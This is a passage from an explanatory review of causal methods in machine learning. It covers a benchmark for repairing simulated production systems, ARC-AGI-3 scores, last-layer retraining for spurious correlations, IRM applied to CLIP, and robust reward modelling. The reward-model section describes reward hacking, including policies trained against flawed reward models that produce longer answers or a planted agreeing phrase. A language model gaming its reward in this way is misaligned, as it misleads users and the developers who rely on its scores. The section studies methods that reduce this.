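*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) added that step. In the main part of the benchmark, a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has started to perform badly. The model can choose among about 25 controls and run 15 experiments, each on 400 simulated units. It then recommends a repair and explains the causes. The descriptions are realistic, but the benchmark assigns each control's causal role at random, so the model can't reliably use knowledge of real greenhouses. A repair succeeds if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best repair found by the researchers' search. The explanation must pass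 a separate check.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best of the twelve models, passing both checks in 43% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol passed both in 32% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. The next table shows the percentage of cases in which the repair alone succeeded, for six of the benchmark's nine causal structures.

| What makes the system hard to repair | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
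|---|---|---|---|
| The cause is hidden and only one setting reaches it | 83 | 61 | 65 |
| One control improves the reported outcome but not the real one | 78 | 72 | 72 |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61 | 50 | 3 |
| The correlation has the opposite sign to the effect | 56 | 39 | 38 |
| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| A treatment helps one group and harms another | 6 | 0 | 0 |

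The two OpenAI models attempted only six systems of each kind, three times each, so 6% is one success in 18 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 60 of each kind. The systems in which the correlation has the wrong sign resemble the drug example, because a repair based only on the records would make things worse. Astra repaired more than half of these systems, which is hard to explain by recall.

Across all nine structures, Astra's repairs succeeded in about 53% of cases, but it fully passed in about 43%. In roughly one case in ten, it found a working repair but gave a causal explanation that failed the check. An agent can therefore intervene successfully with a partly wrong causal model, at least in a single environment.

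The failures also have several sources. Chen and colleagues traced every experiment and found that most of the open-weight models tested a useful control on its own in fewer than half of the systems. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the dose or combination that worked. Models that did try a working repair almost always recommended it. Models also had to keep records, because earlier results carried over only through their notes or through code they ran on the stored data. A low score can therefore reflect poor planning or poor record-keeping as much as poor causal inference.

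In the other part of the benchmark, the question already names the effect or decision to investigate, and models did much better. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94% on the main set of questions in its best set-up. Without access to any data, it scored 49% on a somewhat larger set, so the data probably accounts for roughly half of its score. Astra, the best model at repairs, scored 77% in one set-up and 41% in another. Because scores differ so much between set-ups, it is risky to treat any one of them as a measure of a model's causal ability.

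### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, places a model in unfamiliar turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal, so the model has to discover both by acting. People can solve all the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another.

The arrangements, or harnesses, differ in what the model can carry over from one step to the next. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra had to rely on notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning and condensed long histories, using features OpenAI had designed for it. With this harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes a widely repeated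 comparison of Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels and about half as many on average, so it did not succeed by trying everything. ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration than people even once they could finish the games.

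ARC Prize describes the benchmark as a test of building causal world models and concludes that Astra has passed it. The score is strong evidence that Astra can learn the effects of its actions in a new system. But the games' deterministic rules make them easier than most real systems in one respect. If the player presses a button and a door opens, the player doesn't need to rule out chance or a hidden confounder, and can act many times. In the simulated production systems, with noisy data, confounded records and 15 experiments, the same model gave a working repair and an acceptable explanation less than half the time.

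The score also does not show what internal structure the model has. Richens and Everitt's theorem would support a conclusion about this if Astra had performed well under a full range of known changes to each game's rules, and the later theorem would if Astra had pursued many different goals in each game, but ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a player reaches the goals that the game sets. Astra's notes are more informative. In them, Astra recorded objects, positions and the effects of controls in its own compact algebraic shorthand. However, the notes are output and may not reflect how the network represents the game internally.

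In another setup, Astra could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it began with a pathfinding program, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened in the game. At least part of the world model was therefore ordinary code, which researchers can read and test without understanding the network's internals.

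## Adding invariance constraints to pretrained models

Many causal methods are designed to make a network learn features that stay reliable when the data distribution changes. A network pretrained on large and varied data may already have such features. The remaining problem would then be how much weight to give each one. In most image classifiers, the last layer determines this by computing weighted sums of the features from the rest of the network.

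### Waterbirds and the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found evidence for this in Waterbirds, a data set made by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, and the two mismatched groups contain only 184 and 56 images. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, a model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

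Each network in the table is a ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights and was trained in the ordinary way (ERM) on one of several versions of the data. The table gives each network's worst-group accuracy, in per cent, on pictures with backgrounds and on birds against plain grey.

| Training pictures | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
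| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94 |
| Plain grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network trained on the usual 95% version had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as the one trained on balanced data, but a misleading background often outweighed the bird. The last row shows that hiding the background during training does not make a network robust to backgrounds. A network that saw only grey backgrounds could not learn the spurious correlation, yet it did about as badly on normal pictures as the network that had learned it.

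A simple calculation shows how good features can produce such a low score. Suppose the last layer receives two numbers with independent errors. One describes the bird, and has mean d for waterbirds and −d for landbirds, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The other indicates the background, which matches the bird in 95% of pictures. If both kinds of bird are equally common, the most accurate weights for the training data give an accuracy on mismatched pictures of

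$$\Phi\left(d - \frac{\log 19}{2d}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 19 is the ratio of matching to mismatched backgrounds. If the bird alone allows 94% accuracy, d is about 1.55 and the formula gives 73%, close to the measured 73.8%. On matching pictures the accuracy is 99%. If we refit the weights on data where half of the backgrounds match, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the accuracy is 94% on both kinds of picture. The protection therefore costs about 5 points on the pictures that make up most of the training data.

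Kirichenko and colleagues do the same with a real network. They freeze every layer but the last, then fit a new last layer on a small dataset in which all four groups are equally common. This takes minutes on one graphics processor, even for large ImageNet models. Fitting the layer on new examples worked significantly better than reusing training images. They report that on benchmarks of this kind, the method can match or outperform the best methods of the time, including Group DRO, which minimizes the loss in the worst training group.

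The methods need different labels. Ordinary training needs only the type of bird. Group DRO also needs the background labeled in every training picture, while last-layer retraining needs this only for the small balanced set. Other methods infer the groups from a first network's mistakes, but Kirichenko and colleagues point out that even these use a validation set with many mismatched examples to choose their settings. In every case, a person has decided that the network should classify by the bird rather than the background.

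Because the networks started from ImageNet weights, their knowledge of birds may have come from pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on composite pictures, with an easy digit (0 or 1) in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. The bottom half determined the label. When the top half matched the label in 95% or 99% of training pictures, a new last layer could recover the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the top half always matched, this still worked if the bottom half showed digits or clothes, but worked less well with cars and trucks. A network can therefore fail to learn a useful feature if a much easier one is always available.

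### Frozen features on DomainBed

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, ran a similar test on DomainBed's image collections. They trained a network in the ordinary way on the training environments and froze its features. They then fitted a new last layer using labelled images from all environments, including the test environment, and measured accuracy on other images from that environment. Accuracy was roughly 10 to 15 points higher than the best existing results. It was usually close to the accuracy from training the whole network on all environments, though about 5 points lower in a few environments. Pretrained features were not good enough without ordinary training on the task.

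Rosenfeld and colleagues call this procedure cheating because labelled test images are unavailable in domain generalization. The result shows that suitable weights exist, but it may not be possible to identify them from the training environments.

One method tries to find last-layer weights that work in new environments without using test images. It transforms the features in each environment so that they have the same spread and are uncorrelated. For example, if a feature has a standard deviation of 2 in photographs and 0.5 in sketches, a difference of 2 in photographs counts the same as a difference of 0.5 in sketches. The method also requires the last layer to give every class equal probability at the average point of each training environment, so that differences between those averages cannot influence the prediction. For a new environment, it uses the average of the training adjustments.

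This requires environment labels and assumes that environments differ mainly in such simple transformations. It suits environments with similar class frequencies. If 90% of the pictures in one environment show dogs, that environment's average point lies near the dogs, and forcing the classifier to favor no class there discards useful information.

Rosenfeld and colleagues report that their method matched or beat earlier ones on frozen features. Several older methods that had trailed ordinary training on these benchmarks also did much better when they fit only the last layer, often beating ordinary training. Constraints may thus be more useful for choosing among existing features than for training a whole network.

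### Combining IRM with CLIP

Kirichenko et al. and Rosenfeld et al. worked mostly with networks pretrained on ImageNet. CLIP, which learned from far more varied images and their captions, is harder to improve. Chen, Xiao et al. (2026) tried to improve it in *A Causal Marriage between VLM and IRM from Understanding to Reasoning*, using an objective derived from invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

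The paper assumes that an image and its caption share hidden causes, which split into a class part, such as "dog", and an environment part, such as "forest" or "oil painting". It also assumes that the environment words in a caption do not depend on the class part. The paper states that, under these assumptions and with unlimited data, a version of CLIP's training objective that omits environment words is equivalent to IRM.

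The theorem is less informative than it sounds. In one direction of the proof, the classification risk falls to zero in every training environment. IRM's constraint then holds automatically, as it does for any network that fits every training example, even one that relies on spurious features. The evidence that CLIP's features split into a class part and an environment part is also indirect.

The practical procedure has four steps:

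1. A language model, LLaMA 3.0, reads captions from LAION-400M and picks out one main object and one background or style term in each.
2. The researchers use these terms to build a list of classes and a list of environments.
3. They remove the environment terms from the captions. "An oil painting of a dog in the forest" might become "a dog". They can also swap the shortened captions between images of the same class.
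4. They continue CLIP's training on a mixture of shortened and original captions.

The next table compares the result with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The middle column shows a variant that used class names but no environment information. All figures are percentage accuracy, measured without training on the benchmark's own images.

| Benchmark | OpenCLIP | Class names only | Class names and environments |
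|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 98.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 |
| VLCS | 75.1 | 81.1 | 83.3 |
| OfficeHome | 86.3 | 88.1 | 88.3 |
| NICO++ | 87.6 | 87.8 | 91.8 |
| DomainNet | 75.9 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| Average | 84.6 | 86.4 | 88.0 |

The full method gained 3.4 points on average. More than half of this came from class names alone, which make the captions more like classification labels. The environment information added 1.6 points, mostly on NICO++. For comparison, the paper lists averages of 71.8% with ordinary training and 71.6% with IRM for networks trained directly on the benchmarks. These networks differ from CLIP in several ways, but pretraining probably accounts for much more of the gap between their averages and CLIP's than the constraint does.

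The comparison with OpenCLIP also gives the new method an advantage. Chen and colleagues started their environment list with the benchmarks' own labels, including "sketch", "clipart" and "quickdraw", and matched their class list to the benchmarks' categories. Their procedure also adjusts the training mixture if accuracy under shift stops improving. OpenCLIP had none of this help, and it is unclear from the paper whether OpenCLIP received the same amount of extra training. A fairer test would train OpenCLIP on the original captions for the same additional time and evaluate both models on environments whose names were not on the list.

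Chen and colleagues then used a similar model to score the reasoning steps of a system that solves math problems that include diagrams. They listed terms such as "triangle" and "radius" as causal and "watermark" and "page number" as part of the environment. Adding these scores to the usual training reward raised average accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks from 57.2% to 58.8%. The benefit depended heavily on a good list. Accuracy fell to 52.9% when they skipped the removal of environment terms, and to 48.7% when they used a shorter, cruder list of causal terms.

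### Reward models and spurious features

Developers also use learned scores to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. It is usually a pretrained language model with a new last layer that outputs a score r. In the standard formula, the probability that people prefer the first answer is

$$P(A_1 \succ A_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

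If people often prefer longer answers, a reward model trained on their preferences may learn to reward length itself. Training a language model to maximize that reward then produces longer answers that aren't necessarily better, which is an example of reward hacking. This training also creates a distribution shift, because the reward model has to score answers unlike those it learned from. Combining several reward models can help, but *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* notes that it does not eliminate the problem.

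Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use an invariance penalty. A person names a spurious factor, such as length, and sorts the answers into groups by that factor. Training then minimizes

$$\text{preference loss} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}\left(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\right)$$

where P_m(r) is the distribution of scores in group m, and MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much two distributions differ. The penalty is smallest when long and short answers receive the same range of scores.

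This penalty can be too strict, as can forcing features to have the same distribution in every environment. If long answers are better on average, the penalty applies even to a perfect measure of quality. A conditional version avoids this by comparing long and short answers separately among preferred answers and among rejected ones.

Wang and colleagues tested the method by planting a correlation in the training data. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then trained a language model against each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts. The share was 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one.

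The reduction may be smaller than it looks, because a prompt counts only if all 50 of its answers contain the phrase. If every answer had the same independent chance of containing it, a count of 19.78% of prompts would mean that about 97% of answers still contained the phrase. The user in these prompts also suggested the correct answer, so agreeing was not a mistake. The experiment therefore tests whether the penalty can suppress a known phrase, but it doesn't show whether the penalty stops a model from endorsing false claims.

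In another experiment, they altered collections of reviews so that positive reviews always involved a particular concept, such as food. The table shows percentage accuracy on reviews with the concept, averaged over three concepts. The number in brackets is the average size of the bias towards or away from a positive label when the concept is present.

| Reward model | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
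| Ordinary | 70.1 (13.9) | 73.9 (18.2) | 67.0 (9.9) |
| Conditional penalty | 98.6 (0.6) | 57.6 (6.2) | 82.4 (1.8) |
| Unconditional penalty | 97.7 (3.8) | 88.0 (11.7) | 65.3 (2.3) |

Both penalties reduced the bias on all three datasets, but each lowered accuracy on one of them. With the conditional penalty, the model did only somewhat better than guessing on IMDB. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off for future work, so someone using the method would need reliable test data to choose between the versions.

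### Rewriting the answers

A person can only penalize a spurious factor that they have thought of. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, instead ask a language model to name the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance. Their method, Crome, uses counterfactual data augmentation, which adds altered copies of answers to the training data:

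1. The language model rewrites an answer to make one quality better or worse and tries to leave the rest unchanged. The reward model learns to give the better version a higher score.
2. The researchers pair two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie. Neither answer is any use for that question, so differences in length or style should not affect the score.

For example, a correct explanation of why the sky is blue should score higher than a copy with a factual error. If the question is how to boil an egg, the two should score the same. When Δ is the difference between two scores and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), the loss for a tie is

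$$-\tfrac12\left[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

which is smallest when Δ is zero. (The paper's combined formula gives this term the wrong sign, which would reward large differences.)

The ties are needed because rewriting is imprecise. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, so the reward model could still learn to favour length. The paper's theorem avoids this problem by assuming perfect rewrites and spurious features that do not depend on the good qualities. Under these assumptions, the error grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. In the experiments, every version with ties or similar neutral pairs beat the version without them.

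The next table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. All the reward models started from Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs.

| Reward model | Average | Hard chat questions | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
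| Crome, rewrites by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.8 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| Crome, rewrites by Gemma-3-27B | 85.2 | 68.8 | 83.5 | 91.1 |

Across three starting models and two types of reward model, Crome with Gemini's rewrites beat RRM by 1.1 to 5.5 points on average. It beat RRM by 6.5 to 12.4 points in safety, but did worse on hard chat questions in three of the six comparisons.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that the gain with Gemma's rewrites shows the strength of the causal method, not just the rewriting model's knowledge. But the advantage over RRM was only about half as large with Gemma as with Gemini, so that knowledge seems to matter too. If the rewriting model mistakes a stylistic feature for a real quality, the reward model will learn the same mistake from Crome's training data.

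They also tested the models on reWordBench, which alters the wording or format of questions and answers without changing their meaning. The benchmark was not yet public, so they rebuilt it with advice from its creators. With Gemini's rewrites, Crome beat the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. However, its accuracy was 19.8% lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench, compared with a 21.5% drop for RRM. Much of its lead on reWordBench therefore reflects higher accuracy in general, since the alterations reduced its accuracy only slightly less than RRM's.

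*Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* observes that counterfactual augmentation and invariance penalties often rely on external annotations. These two reward methods both do, since a person names the spurious factor in one and a language model names the good qualities in the other. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) instead measures how well a model can reconstruct the question from the answer. This should be easier when the answer addresses the question than when it is merely long or polite. Adding this signal improved accuracy on RewardBench by 3.6% over an ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model. The result supports the idea of rewarding relevance directly, but it does not replicate either 2025 method.
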